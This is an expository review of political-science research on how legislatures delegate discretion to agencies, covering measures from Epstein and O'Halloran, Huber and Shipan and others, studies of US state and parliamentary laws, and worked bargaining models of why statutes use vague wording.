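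The amount of authority Congress delegates varies widely by subject. In Epstein and O'Halloran's figures, bills from the House committees on taxation, the budget, House rules and House administration delegate the least. Bills on agriculture and public works delegate a good deal, even though members like to use them to direct money to their districts. A regression can adjust for such differences only as far as its variables describe them. Bolton and Thrower would prefer repeated observations of the same agency or policy area over time.

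A sample of separate laws also cannot show when Congress takes discretion away from an agency, because a law that repeals an agency's power and a law that leaves the power untouched can both score 0. Major laws often delegate to several agencies at once, and it is unclear how to divide one score among them.

Bolton and Thrower also object that the score counts each kind of constraint only once, however often it appears. A law with a hundred time limits therefore scores as less constrained than one with one time limit and one reporting requirement. This understates how heavily some laws constrain agencies. The method can also overstate the constraint, because one reporting duty attached to a minor provision reduces the score for everything the law delegates. If laws grew longer during the decades when divided government was common, the constraint ratio could have risen simply because longer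 laws have more places for each kind of constraint to appear.

Equal weights cause a related problem. Power to cut tariffs by half counts the same as power over a minor grant, if both provisions are classed as major and as delegating significant discretion. A duty to send Congress a report counts as much as a legislative veto, which let Congress block an agency's decision without passing a new law until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1983. Epstein and O'Halloran's book includes a factor analysis of the constraints, a technique that looks for common patterns behind a set of variables and shows how closely each variable follows them. It can show which constraints tend to appear together, but not how strongly any of them binds an agency, since that depends on what happens after the law passes.

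The third objection concerns the summaries. Bolton and Thrower compared the summaries of two laws, from opposite ends of the scale, with the laws' full texts. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 scored 0. It capped the number of federal civilian employees at its June 1966 level, but it also let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacant posts between agencies whenever the director thought this necessary or appropriate. This gave the director considerable power to decide which agencies would shrink.

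The other law, a 1961 appropriation of $500 million for development projects in Latin America, scored 100 percent. It forbade lending the money at rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive, or above the legal rate in the borrowing country. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee also asked for an account of the loans twice a year. Agencies often treat instructions in such reports much like law, because they need the committee's goodwill for their next budget.

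The 1968 law is the clearer error. Even a coder who read the whole 1961 statute might have given it the same score, because the interest-rate limit concerns substance and is not among the fourteen constraints, and the reporting duty is in the committee's report. The 1961 case is therefore mainly an objection to the list of constraints and to the decision to leave out committee reports.

The two examples also don't show that the summaries produced the gap between unified and divided government. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 1961 and 1968, so correcting the scores would raise one law's score under unified government and lower another's. The Social Security act of 1973, which counts as delegating nothing despite its waiver power, was passed under divided government, and correcting its score would narrow the gap slightly. Coding errors would seriously distort the comparison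 only if they were more common, or ran in a different direction, under one kind of government. That could happen if journalists wrote more about limits on agencies when Congress and the president were fighting over them. Researchers could test this by coding a random sample of full statutes passed under each kind of government.

Bolton and Thrower instead measure an agency's discretion by its total budget authority, the money Congress gives it each year, weighted by the number of pages of instructions in the appropriations committees' reports. An agency with more money and fewer pages of instructions counts as having more discretion. The measure covers fiscal years 1980 to 2013 and includes every agency each year, so it can show discretion going down as well as up. But a large budget may consist mostly of payments that the law fixes, and one sentence of instructions can restrict an agency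 more than several pages do.

Bolton and Thrower's new measure supports Epstein and O'Halloran's earlier result: Congress gives agencies more discretion when it is ideologically closer to the president. The two studies use different summaries and lists of major laws, so their agreement makes it less likely that the link between conflict and discretion is a product of the original scoring. It does not confirm the size of the effect. Other researchers have measured discretion by the length or wording of statutes.

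### Laws on defense

Defense laws have the highest average discretion in Epstein and O'Halloran's comparison of House committees. In the draft, the three laws from the Armed Services Committee average 50.33 percent, against about 19 percent for all laws. The difference between defense and other subjects is several times larger than the difference between unified and divided government.

There are good reasons to expect Congress to delegate more on defense. Military decisions often depend on secret or rapidly changing information, and the executive has far more military expertise than Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran note that Congress has usually left the details of defense policy to the executive to keep decisions and action unified.

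But three laws are too few to establish an average for defense. The other law in the sample with a delegation ratio of 100 percent is a 1969 law on the military draft. If it is one of the three, the other two average only about 25 percent, not far above the figure for all laws, and one short law would account for most of the apparent difference. Short laws also tend to have extreme ratios, since a law with a single major provision can only have a ratio of 0 or 100 percent.

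The draft law shows how much such a score can leave out. It repealed a ban on changing the order in which the government called men up for service, which allowed President Nixon to introduce a lottery. The law received the highest possible score, even though a Democratic Congress passed it under a Republican president. But Nixon had asked for this change, and it concerned one question about conscription. The law did not let the president use the armed forces as he chose, so its score is weak evidence of how Congress would write a mandate for military operations.

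The sample also leaves out most of what Congress tells the military. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since the early 1960s, and three laws can include only a small fraction of them. Grouping laws by committee also omits some laws on the use of force, such as the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Bolton and Thrower offer broader evidence because their budget data cover the defense agencies every year. They find that agencies receive more discretion during military combat. They also find support for the "two presidencies" thesis that Congress defers to the president more in foreign and defense policy than in domestic policy. These results make it more plausible that defense differs from other policy areas, but they concern money and the instructions attached to it. A large wartime budget with few pages of instructions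 may let the Pentagon decide what to buy while other laws and orders still limit when its forces may fire.

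## Evidence from US states and parliamentary democracies

The federal laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample all came from one legislature under one constitution, so they provide little evidence about whether a distrustful legislature also needs staff and time to write detailed limits, or what happens when its two chambers disagree. John Huber and Charles Shipan studied these questions in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), which compares health laws across the US states and labor laws across 19 parliamentary democracies. In the states, laws were more detailed when the legislature faced a governor from the other party, but less detailed when different parties controlled the two chambers.

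### Four influences on detail

Huber and Shipan assume that politicians care about policy, either for its own sake or because it helps them win elections. They argue that four factors affect how much detail politicians put into a law: policy conflict with the agency, legislative capacity, bargaining with others who must consent to the law, and the controls available outside the statute.

Policy conflict gives legislators a motive to write detailed laws, as in the reservoir model, but they also need the capacity. A part-time legislature with few staff may distrust the governor's health department as much as a full-time one does but be unable to draft fifty pages on how to pay hospitals. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, adds that the effects of conflict and capacity are most likely to depend on each other where capacity is generally low. Where most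 legislatures can write detailed laws, conflict can have an effect of its own.

Bargaining matters because legislators who want limits may not be able to pass them if a second chamber trusts the agency and refuses, or if the governor vetoes them. The theory therefore predicts that agencies get more discretion when the two chambers are in conflict. Legislators also need less detailed statutes if they can correct an agency in other ways, such as through friendly courts or a legislative veto, which some states kept after the Supreme Court ended it for Congress.

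Divided government, as political scientists usually define it, includes two situations that this theory treats differently:

| Party control | Chambers that want tight limits | Expected detail |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds the governorship and both chambers | Neither | Low |
| One party holds both chambers, the other the governorship | Both | High |
| Each party holds one chamber | One, which the other can block | Lower than when both chambers oppose the governor |

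Epstein and O'Halloran's comparison of averages grouped Congresses with split chambers together with those in which the president's opponents controlled both chambers. The chambers were split from 1981 to 1986, for example, when Republicans held the presidency and the Senate while Democrats held the House. If split chambers weaken limits, the federal averages understate how tightly a united opposition Congress constrains a president.

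### Medicaid laws in the states

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and every state helps to run and pay for it. In the mid-1990s many states were moving to managed care, in which a state typically pays a health plan a fixed sum per patient instead of paying doctors for each service. Their legislatures were therefore dealing with much the same problem. Comparing their laws avoids a weakness of the federal sample, in which differences between tax laws and public works laws could be mistaken for effects of party control.

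Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, analyzed all the bills affecting Medicaid recipients that the states enacted over two years. They treated longer laws as more detailed and as leaving the agency less discretion. They measured a legislature's capacity by its professionalism, which political scientists usually judge by members' pay, staff and time in session.

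Summarizing results from the states in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, Huber and Shipan (2002) write that party control, professionalism and legislative vetoes all influenced how much policy detail went into law. With Madelaine Pfahler, they had found in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (2001), a study of Medicaid laws from 1995 and 1996, that legislatures relied more on detailed statutes when government was divided, when the two chambers agreed with each other, when the legislature was more professional, and when it had no legislative veto.

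Huber and Shipan also test rival explanations. A majority that expects to lose the next election might write detailed laws to bind its successors, and a party that favors active government might write longer health laws whoever is governor. The researchers therefore included measures of electoral competition, changes in party control and each party's views on how active government should be. But there are only fifty states, and different parties controlled the two chambers in a minority of them, so the estimate for conflict between chambers depends on fairly few cases.

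Idaho passed a short, general law authorizing an agency to set up Medicaid managed care, while Texas's law specified the system's design in much more detail. In 1995 and 1996, Republicans controlled all of Idaho's government, whereas Texas had a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature. The contrast fits the theory, but Texas also had a far larger Medicaid program, which might need a longer law under any governor.

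The result for split chambers is the most relevant to the rival claim that disagreement produces vague laws, but it has two possible explanations. Suppose the Senate wants to fix the payment for a doctor's visit at $40, while the House trusts the agency to choose. If the House rejects the figure, the law leaves the payment to the agency. In the second explanation, both chambers want a fixed figure, but the Senate insists on $40 and the House on $60, so they might settle on "reasonable payment". The agency chooses the payment in both cases, and researchers cannot tell them apart by counting the words in the law.

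Rising costs in Michigan show why legislators wanted control over Medicaid. Between 1990 and 1994 the number of people eligible there rose by nearly 25 percent, while spending rose by 97 percent, from about $2.1 billion to $4.1 billion, or from about $1,770 to $2,800 per eligible person. By 1995 Medicaid took up a fifth of the state's budget. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Legislation, Agency Policymaking, and Medicaid in Michigan*, interviewed legislators, health officials and interest groups about the state's attempt to contain these costs. They conclude that divided government was important, but they don't treat the case as a test of their theory. Legislative capacity and the controls outside the statute stayed the same throughout the period, so their effects could not be seen in this case.

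### Labor laws in parliamentary democracies

Huber and Shipan compared labor laws across 19 parliamentary democracies because all of these countries legislate on labor. The countries share no program like Medicaid, and no single issue required them all to legislate at the same time.

Coalition partners who distrust another party's minister can use detailed laws to hold the minister to what they agreed. Parties outside the cabinet whose votes a minority government needs have a similar reason to want detail, because they have no ministers to protect their interests. If distrust has the larger effect, both kinds of government should write longer laws than a single-party majority government. If coalition partners mostly handle disagreement by leaving wording vague, their laws should tend to be shorter.

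According to Huber and Shipan, coalitions write longer laws. Their rule that more policy conflict means less discretion applies to both parliamentary and presidential systems. They conclude in their book's last chapter, *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* (Huber and Shipan 2002), that the differences in detail they observed are systematic and even predictable.

This evidence counts against the view that coalition bargaining mainly produces short, open-ended laws, but it is weaker than the evidence from the US states. Labor law ranges from strikes to sick pay, so the laws being compared vary more in subject than the Medicaid laws do. The same rule takes more words in some languages than in others, and lawyers in different countries follow different drafting traditions. These differences are hard to separate from the effect of government type, because some countries, such as the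 Netherlands, always have coalitions, while others, such as Britain in the second half of the twentieth century, almost never do.

Two laws on sexual harassment show that coalition government alone cannot explain how precisely laws are written. Ireland's law was precise and explicit, while Germany's was much more ambiguous, yet coalitions governed both countries throughout the 1990s. Something else must account for the difference, such as how far the coalition partners disagreed about harassment, what the courts could be expected to do, or how each country's lawyers usually draft laws.

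Evidence on disagreement among lawmakers also comes from the European Community, where the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states, adopts laws that the European Commission often carries out. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) reports a finding by the political scientist Fabio Franchino that the Council delegates more to the Commission when the member states' preferences converge. If governments usually dealt with disagreement by handing the disputed question to the Commission, the Council should delegate more when preferences diverge. But Franchino coded whether provisions delegate policy authority, so his count could miss a vague term in a provision that delegates nothing openly.

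### Whether longer laws leave less discretion

To see what the extra words in longer laws were about, Huber and Shipan sorted the text of the Medicaid laws into general language, rules about clients (who takes part and what care they receive), rules about providers (who supplies the care and on what terms), and a miscellaneous group that included definitions, quality and finance. Wikisum reports that a law with many words in one group usually had many in the others. Longer laws therefore tended to cover the whole subject more fully, not just one part of it.

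They also separated policy language from procedural language, which limits discretion less. Longer statutes generally consisted mostly of policy language, and procedural language was even less common in Europe than in the United States. These checks make length a reasonable guide to how much policy a legislature has written down.

Word counts do not measure precision. "The agency shall pay providers 40 dollars a visit" has 9 words and fixes the amount. "The agency shall pay providers such amounts as it considers fair and reasonable in light of local conditions and the needs of patients" has 23 words, all of them about policy, and leaves the amount almost entirely open. A coalition that cannot agree may also lengthen a law by adding each partner's favorite principle without ranking them. The greater length of coalition laws is therefore only indirect evidence that partners leave ministers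 less choice.

A limit written in a few ordinary words can also turn out to be unclear. Bitzer (2004), in *Deciding to Delegate*, describes a Connecticut law that defined podiatry as the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "foot ailments". In 1988 the state's podiatry board ruled that the foot includes the ankle, which podiatrists had been treating for years. The state medical society challenged the ruling in court.

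### Counting provisions by computer

Vannoni and his co-authors tried to improve on word counts without having people read every law. They ran a parser, a program that identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence, on the full text of the laws US state legislatures passed in the twentieth century. They then used rules to sort the sentences by legal form. "The governor shall act" counts as a delegation, "the governor shall not act" as a constraint and "the governor may act" as a permission.

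The parser is better at finding delegations than constraints. When Vannoni and colleagues ran it on more than 150 European laws that Franchino had coded by hand, its counts explained 44 percent of the variation in the hand counts for delegations but only 6 percent for constraints. The researchers suggest that the hand coding of constraints may have been subjective. In a separate blind check of delegations, the parser agreed with human coders more than 80 percent of the time.

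The main test of party control covers 1935 to 2010. For each state and two-year period, it scores delegation to the governor as:

delegation = D/M − (C/M) × (D/M)

D is the number of statements that delegate to the governor, C is the number that constrain the governor, and M is the total number of statements in the laws of that period. The regressions allow for lasting differences between states and for changes over time that affected all states. Unified government raises the score by about 0.005, or half a percentage point. The effect is in the same direction as Epstein and O'Halloran's result for Congress.

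However, the evidence is not strong. In a version that also controls for civil service reform, the estimate is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0027, for a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.010. The estimate is narrowly statistically significant at the 5 percent level when the score leaves out constraints.

Constraints hardly affect the state score. Suppose a state's laws contain 10,000 statements, of which 100 delegate to the governor and 10 constrain the governor. The score is 0.00999. If 100 statements constrained the governor instead of 10, the score would fall only to 0.0099. The score is therefore close to a measure of how often laws delegate to the governor. Epstein and O'Halloran divided the number of kinds of constraint by fourteen, so constraints made a real difference to their score.

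The score counts duties assigned to the governor, even when they involve no discretion. It treats "The governor shall issue a license to every applicant over 21" as a delegation, although the governor has no choice, and excludes "The governor may set the fee" as a permission, although the governor can choose the amount. It also misses delegations to a health department or licensing board, because the governor is not the subject of the sentence. Walters and Ash (2023) point out in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* that legislatures can also delegate through imprecise wording. The parser would detect a command to pay "reasonable" fees, but not that the word "reasonable" leaves the amount open.

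Party control may also change what laws are about. Craig (2023), in *Governing Through Gridlock*, studied 165,000 bills introduced in 13 states in selected sessions between 1881 and 1997. Under divided government, legislators introduced as many bills as before, but more concerned particular districts and fewer changed statewide policy. A bill about a local road seldom needs to give the governor a task. A shift toward such bills could therefore lower the delegation score under divided government even if party control did not change how legislators treated governors on any given subject.

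In a second test, Vannoni and colleagues measure detail by the number of legal provisions. They examine how this number changed when states adopted merit systems, which hire and promote officials for their qualifications and make them harder to dismiss for political reasons. The number of provisions rose by about 15 percent, beginning in the two-year period after the reform. They interpret the increase as legislatures putting more limits in the law beforehand because they had lost control over officials afterward. If expertise had made legislators more willing to trust officials, the number should have fallen.

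Divided government had no clear effect on the number of provisions in the same regressions. The estimate is a fall of about 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 3 percent. This does not support a central prediction about detail, but the number of provisions is a loose measure of detail. It counts permissions and delegations along with constraints, so a law that adds ten new powers for an agency registers as more detailed. It also depends on how much a state legislates, which the same three researchers measured using text analysis in *More Laws, More Growth?* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni 2022). A legislature that passes twice as many laws of the same kind will double its provisions without making any law more detailed.

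Divided government may also make laws more detailed indirectly, through civil service reform. In *Divided Government, Delegation, and Civil Service Reform*, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni find that states tended to adopt these reforms under divided government, especially when different parties held the two chambers. If the reforms then led legislatures to write more provisions, a regression that holds civil service reform constant omits this indirect effect.

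### Welfare laws and the power to appoint

In *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies*, Volden (2002) found no general association between unified government and delegation. Volden examined the powers that state legislatures gave to agencies from 1935 to 1996 under Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a program of cash support for poor families. Legislatures delegated under both divided and unified government, but the procedures they chose and the powers of appointment they granted differed. According to Vannoni and colleagues' account of the results, legislatures gave governors more power to appoint members of welfare boards when one party controlled both branches.

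Volden's result therefore contradicts the simplest version of the theory but supports its reasoning about distrust. A legislature that needs an expert agency may delegate to it no matter who is governor, and protect itself by deciding who runs the agency. Measures of only how much power a law grants would not show this protection, much as the federal discretion score does not record whether power goes to a cabinet department or an independent commission.

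The need for expertise also affected delegation. Volden found that legislators relied on agencies to resolve uncertainty, especially when they had little information of their own. Bitzer similarly found that more professional legislatures left agencies less discretion in the welfare laws that 16 states enacted from 1998 to 2000. Bitzer classified each law's language by whether it delegated, withheld or constrained power, so the evidence that legislative capacity matters does not depend on the length of laws alone.

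The relation between party control and an agency's powers can also weaken over time. Wikisum summarizes a formal model, also by Volden, in which executives fight to keep their existing powers when government changes from unified to divided. Suppose a Democratic legislature gives broad powers to a Democratic governor's welfare department. If Republicans then win the legislature and pass a bill repealing those powers, the governor can veto it. Groll and O'Halloran, summarizing this line of research, write that legislatures rarely take back discretion once they have delegated it. Distrust should therefore show more clearly in new grants of power than in the total that agencies hold, much of which may date from years when one party controlled both branches.

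### What legislatures expect from courts

Courts are one of the controls outside the statute. In *Legislatures, Courts, and Statutory Control of the Bureaucracy across the U.S. States*, McGrath (2013) returned to the Medicaid laws of 1995 and 1996 and counted the words each state added. Legislatures wrote longer, more constraining laws when state courts were moderately likely to intervene on their behalf than when intervention was very likely or very unlikely, so courts did not simply substitute for statutory detail.

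A plausible reason is that detail is worth the effort only if it changes what happens in court. If judges will side with the legislature anyway, a general instruction may be enough. If they will side with the governor whatever the law contains, adding detail achieves little. When judges fall between these extremes, a precise rule can give them grounds for a ruling they would not otherwise make. The reservoir model with unreliable enforcement similarly implies that limits an agency can ignore are of little value to the legislature that writes them.

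### Counting vague terms directly

Most of these studies measure how much legislatures write or how often they delegate, but the claim about vague compromises is about what particular words mean. Language models can now search laws for vague wording. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to find vague terms, circular references, contradictory clauses and questions left for later regulation in 20 Greek laws. The model found 312 instances, about 16 per law. A simpler program that searched for fixed phrases such as "reasonable period" and "by Ministerial Decision" found 214.

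The larger number could reflect vague passages that the fixed phrases missed, or false alarms by the model. The categories also need to be separated before anyone can use them to study political bargaining. "Reasonable period" may leave unclear how long an official has to act, whereas "by Ministerial Decision" can be a clear grant of power to a minister. Cross-references can also distort measures based on length, because a one-line provision can import several pages of exact rules from another statute. A direct test would count unclear terms separately from open grants of discretion and compare laws on the same subject under coalitions and single-party governments. If coalition laws were longer and also contained more unclear terms, distrust and compromise would both be shaping the same texts.

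## How bargaining among lawmakers produces vague wording

The spatial model does not cover how lawmakers with different goals agree on one text. When any of them can block the bill, an undefined term may be the only one they all accept. This kind of vagueness comes from conflict within the enacting coalition, and it can give the implementer a great deal of discretion even if nobody in the coalition trusts the implementer.

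### How an open term gets a bill passed

Suppose a legislature wants to clean up old waste dumps and must decide who pays. Some companies dumped waste when it was legal. The House majority wants them to pay nothing, while the Senate majority wants them to pay the full cost. Neither chamber can pass a law alone.

Suppose the House and Senate disagree about how much companies should pay to clean up waste they left legally. If the bill names a share, voters can see who gave way, and charging companies half the cost would let critics on both sides accuse their leaders of surrender. The bill could instead require payment from "those responsible" for the waste. House leaders can then tell business groups that nobody is responsible for doing something legal, while Senate leaders tell residents that whoever left the waste is responsible for it. Both chambers pass the bill, and a few years later an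 agency demands payment from a company. The company refuses, and an official or a judge has to decide what "responsible" means.

Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, describe the extreme case as a statute that credibly supports several inconsistent readings. Legislators on opposite sides can each say that they won, and keep saying so as long as courts issue conflicting rulings. *Laws as blades* (2025), an article that classifies laws by breadth and precision, uses "dilution" to mean vague wording that leaves room for interpretation when agreement is hard to reach. It treats delegation and exemptions as separate methods. The two chambers could use those too, by letting the agency set the share or by exempting small companies, but readers would then see more easily what each side had conceded.

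Grundfest and Pritchard's test case is a clause in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage weak lawsuits by investors. The clause requires investors who allege fraud to state facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. The federal appeals court in New York already used this phrase, and it allowed investors to meet the standard by showing that the defendant had a motive and an opportunity to commit fraud. Congress borrowed the phrase, but negotiators for the two chambers dropped a Senate amendment that would have written more of the court's approach into the law. Some supporters said the act adopted the New York standard, while others said it set a stricter one. President Clinton vetoed the bill, partly over this clause, and Congress overrode the veto.

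Grundfest and Pritchard reason that if judges' methods of interpretation work, different judges who read the same words and the same legislative record should reach consistent results. Appeals courts disagreed about whether motive and opportunity were still enough, and the Supreme Court did not set a common test until 2007. The conflicting rulings show that the words could be read in several ways. They don't prove that legislators planned this, but the negotiators had a clearer text in the dropped amendment and did not use it.

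### A worked example

In the waste bill, let the companies' share of the cost range from 0, where they pay nothing, to 1, where they pay everything. The House wants 0, the Senate wants 1, and a precise compromise would set the share at 0.5. Under the vague text, a later reading of "responsible" will set it at either 0 or 1. The House thinks it has a 0.7 chance of getting the reading it wants, and the Senate thinks it has a 0.6 chance.

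Suppose first that each side's loss is the distance between the result and what it wants. Under the compromise, each side loses 0.5. Under the vague text, the House loses nothing if it gets its reading and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.3. The Senate's is 0.4. Both therefore prefer the vague text to the compromise. No other share would be acceptable to both, because the House would accept 0.3 at most and the Senate would insist on at least 0.6.

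Squaring the losses, as in the reservoir model, changes the result. Each side then loses 0.25 under the compromise, while the expected losses from the vague text stay at 0.3 and 0.4, because the square of 1 is 1. Both sides therefore prefer the compromise to the risk of losing everything.

But a precise text also takes longer to negotiate and makes each side's concession public. If this adds 0.2 to each side's loss from the compromise, that loss rises to 0.45 and both choose the vague text again.

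| Text | House's expected loss | Senate's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vague text, with linear or squared losses | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Half share, linear losses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half share, squared losses | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half share, squared losses and a bargaining cost of 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A smaller bargaining cost can rule out a precise text. With squared losses, the House rejects the half share once the cost exceeds 0.05, while the Senate accepts it up to 0.15. The Senate could keep the House in the deal by lowering the share to 0.45, but only until the cost reaches about 0.10. Above that level, every precise share leaves at least one side worse off than the vague text would.

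### Optimism, bargaining costs and deadlines

The two sides' estimates add up to 1.3, so at least one side is too optimistic. Parties can easily make this mistake when they hear mostly from their own lawyers. If both sides instead agreed that the House had a 0.6 chance of winning, then with linear losses the vague text would give the House an expected loss of 0.4 and the Senate 0.6, the same as a precise share of 0.4. With squared losses, both would prefer that share unless bargaining over precise wording added more than 0.24 to each side's loss. Optimism lowers that threshold to about 0.10, but vague compromises can happen without it.

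Bargaining takes time. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator*, an essay in an online magazine, describes clarity as rising ever more slowly with the hours spent on a bill and never reaching perfection. Legislators stop drafting when another hour would be worth more to them elsewhere. Some ambiguity would therefore remain even in a bill that everyone supported, and disagreement adds to it by making each clear sentence harder to produce.

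Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, calls this ambiguity a legislative market failure because courts, litigants and private businesses bear costs that Congress does not fully take into account. In the example, neither chamber's losses include those of a company that spends five years in court over the word "responsible". Lawmakers may therefore choose vague wording even where a precise text would cost the country less overall.

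A deadline can produce a vague law that neither side would have chosen with more time. Suppose losses are squared, money for the cleanup runs out in two days, and each side would lose 0.5 if there were no law. Both would prefer the half share, under which each would lose only 0.25, but there is no time to work out how to calculate it. They pass the vague text because their expected losses under it, 0.3 and 0.4, are smaller than their losses with no law.

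### Who will interpret the text

Both sides can more easily be optimistic about how the law will be interpreted if they don't know who will interpret it. If they knew which official would decide, their predictions would tend to converge.

The risk also depends on which kind of institution interprets the statute. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson models a risk-averse legislator who must choose whether to delegate interpretation to an agency or to the courts. Agencies tend to take a consistent line across issues but change it when a new administration arrives. Courts are steadier over time, but different judges lean different ways on different issues. Delegating to courts therefore spreads the legislator's risk across issues, while delegating to an agency spreads it over time.

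This can change the result of the example. Suppose the waste law has three equally important vague terms, different judges will read them independently, and each side's loss is the square of its distance from the average result. With the same odds as before, the House's expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and the Senate's from 0.4 to 0.24. Both now prefer the vague text to the half share, which gives each a loss of 0.25, even if there is no bargaining cost. If a single agency head reads all three terms the same way, the expected losses stay at 0.3 and 0.4.

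Courts may instead lead lawmakers to write more detailed statutes if those lawmakers want to keep influencing a policy after they enact it. *Legislating for Litigation*, a *California Law Review* article that uses data on major federal regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, argues that legislators have reason to settle more policy in the statute when they rely on private lawsuits for enforcement. Courts are harder to supervise than agencies and less able to make policy. A committee can summon an agency head to a hearing to explain how the agency interprets "responsible", but it has no comparable power over a judge.

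A side that expects a hostile implementer has good reason to insist on detail. Suppose the president shares the Senate's view and the president's appointee will decide what "responsible" means. The House now puts its chance of a favorable reading at only 0.1, so its expected loss from the vague text is 0.9. The half share is much better for the House, even with squared losses and the bargaining cost of 0.2. The Senate would be happy with the vague text, but the House will block it as long as it can accept having no law. The same logic could explain Huber and Shipan's finding that coalitions write longer laws, because coalition partners usually know which party's minister will carry out the text.

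In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff members responsible for drafting, nearly all of them lawyers working for committees or the two chambers' nonpartisan drafting offices. Thirty-two said that Chevron deference, under which courts then accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear terms, gave them a reason to be more specific when they wanted to control an agency. One said that if an agency's past behavior shows it won't cooperate, "you put it in black and white". Another said that drafters of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 knew about the agency's problems and deliberately left little ambiguity.

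However, distrust of an agency does not always follow party lines. Forty percent of the counsels said that having the same party in control of Congress and the White House was always or often relevant to whether drafters meant an agency to fill gaps, 36 percent said it was sometimes relevant, and 22 percent said it rarely or never was. Some cared more about an agency's reputation than about the president's party, and thirteen pointed out that drafters expect administrations to change. Ten years after a law passes, an administration of a different party may be interpreting it.

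Since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024, vague terms have been somewhat less risky for an opposition party. Lawmakers who expect sympathetic judges may now accept wording they would once have rejected, while those who fear the courts have more reason to demand detail.

Detail protects a distrustful side only if the implementer obeys it. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) study why judges write vague opinions, even though earlier research found that officials are less likely to implement them than clear ones. In their model, vagueness can let better-informed officials work out the policy, much as a vague statute does. It can also make defiance harder to detect, whereas defiance of a clear order shows everyone that the court is weak. But a vague opinion also puts less public pressure on officials to comply.

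In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that schools should desegregate "with all deliberate speed," and Southern states used this vague phrase to justify delay. The justices were unanimous, so a text can be vague without an open split among its authors. A legislature that expects the executive to ignore a precise limit might likewise choose vague wording to avoid a visible defeat.

Leaving a question open also moves the bargaining from the legislature to the agency, where some groups have more influence than others. The political scientist Theodore Lowi made this a central criticism of American government in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He argued that Congress had come to hand out broad powers without clear standards, and that agencies then settled policy by bargaining with organized interests. People without an organization had little say, and officials had no firm rule to apply when a powerful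 group pressed them. Lowi wanted Congress to write clear standards and the Supreme Court to strike down delegations that lacked them, as it had in 1935.

Unlike the bargaining model, Lowi's explanation attributes vague laws to a belief, common in both parties, that government should accommodate every organized interest. If that belief is the main cause, lawmakers should write vague laws even when they agree with one another, whereas if bargaining is the main cause, vagueness should increase when they disagree. Lowi's argument rests on the history of American government, which cannot separate the two effects, but interviews and comparisons of bills provide some evidence.

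### What drafters and bills show

Nourse and Schacter (2002) found in an early interview study, *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, that drafters valued clear text but often put getting something done and reaching agreement first. According to Gluck and Bressman's summary, the staffers thought that the pressures of time and compromise made ambiguity inevitable. Nourse and Schacter interviewed only eighteen people, sixteen from the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's drafting office. They asked open-ended questions and did not report what share gave each reason. The Judiciary Committee is also unusual because almost all its staff are lawyers, and they are reputed to draft better than other committees' counsels. If they could not avoid ambiguity, other drafters probably couldn't either.

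Gluck and Bressman's survey was much broader. In 2011 and 2012 they put the same 171 questions to staff from 26 committees and both drafting offices, with the two parties and the two chambers about equally represented. The answers on the causes of ambiguity were nearly unanimous:

| Reason for ambiguity in statutes | Share of counsels who named it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
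| Lack of time | 92% |
| Wish to leave decisions to an agency | 91% |

All but one or two of the 137 respondents therefore recognized the need for consensus as a cause of vague wording. But more than nine in ten also named each of the other causes, so the survey cannot show which is most common. A counsel who had seen one vague compromise in twenty years could give the same answer as one who saw them every week. "Need for consensus" also covers more than failure to agree, since drafters may keep a text general to win over members who have no firm view.

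Timing and selection may have influenced the answers. During the interviews, Republicans held the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, so agreement was especially hard to reach. Gluck and Bressman also relied on volunteers from a population of about 650 counsels instead of a random sample, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in drafting.

Other answers help to distinguish a failed agreement from deliberate delegation. Ninety-nine percent of the counsels said that drafters meant agencies to settle details of implementation, but only 28 percent said the same of major policy questions, and 33 percent of questions with major political significance. So when a large question is left open, drafters often did not want the agency to answer it. One counsel said that "sometimes you have to punt", and another explained that they might leave language ambiguous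 "when we can't reach agreement".

A few counsels described the opposite pattern. One said that drafters can be less precise and leave more to an agency when there is more consensus, and another said that politically sensitive issues push Congress to be more specific. These comments fit the distrust theory better than the bargaining theory. As individual remarks, they are little evidence of how common either pattern is, but they show that experienced drafters have seen conflict lead to both vague and specific wording.

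Counsels also told Gluck and Bressman that they sometimes include redundant wording to satisfy political stakeholders. Compromise can therefore make a bill longer without making it more exact.

VanSickle-Ward (2014), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, directly measured how specific statutes were, using more than 250 health and welfare bills that 44 states passed in the 1990s and 2000s, along with interviews of policymakers. On prominent issues, such as mental health parity (the requirement that insurers cover mental illness on similar terms to physical illness), partisan discord, a diversity of interest groups and divisions within the executive branch made laws more ambiguous. These factors explained ambiguity better than limits on legislators' expertise or capacity did.

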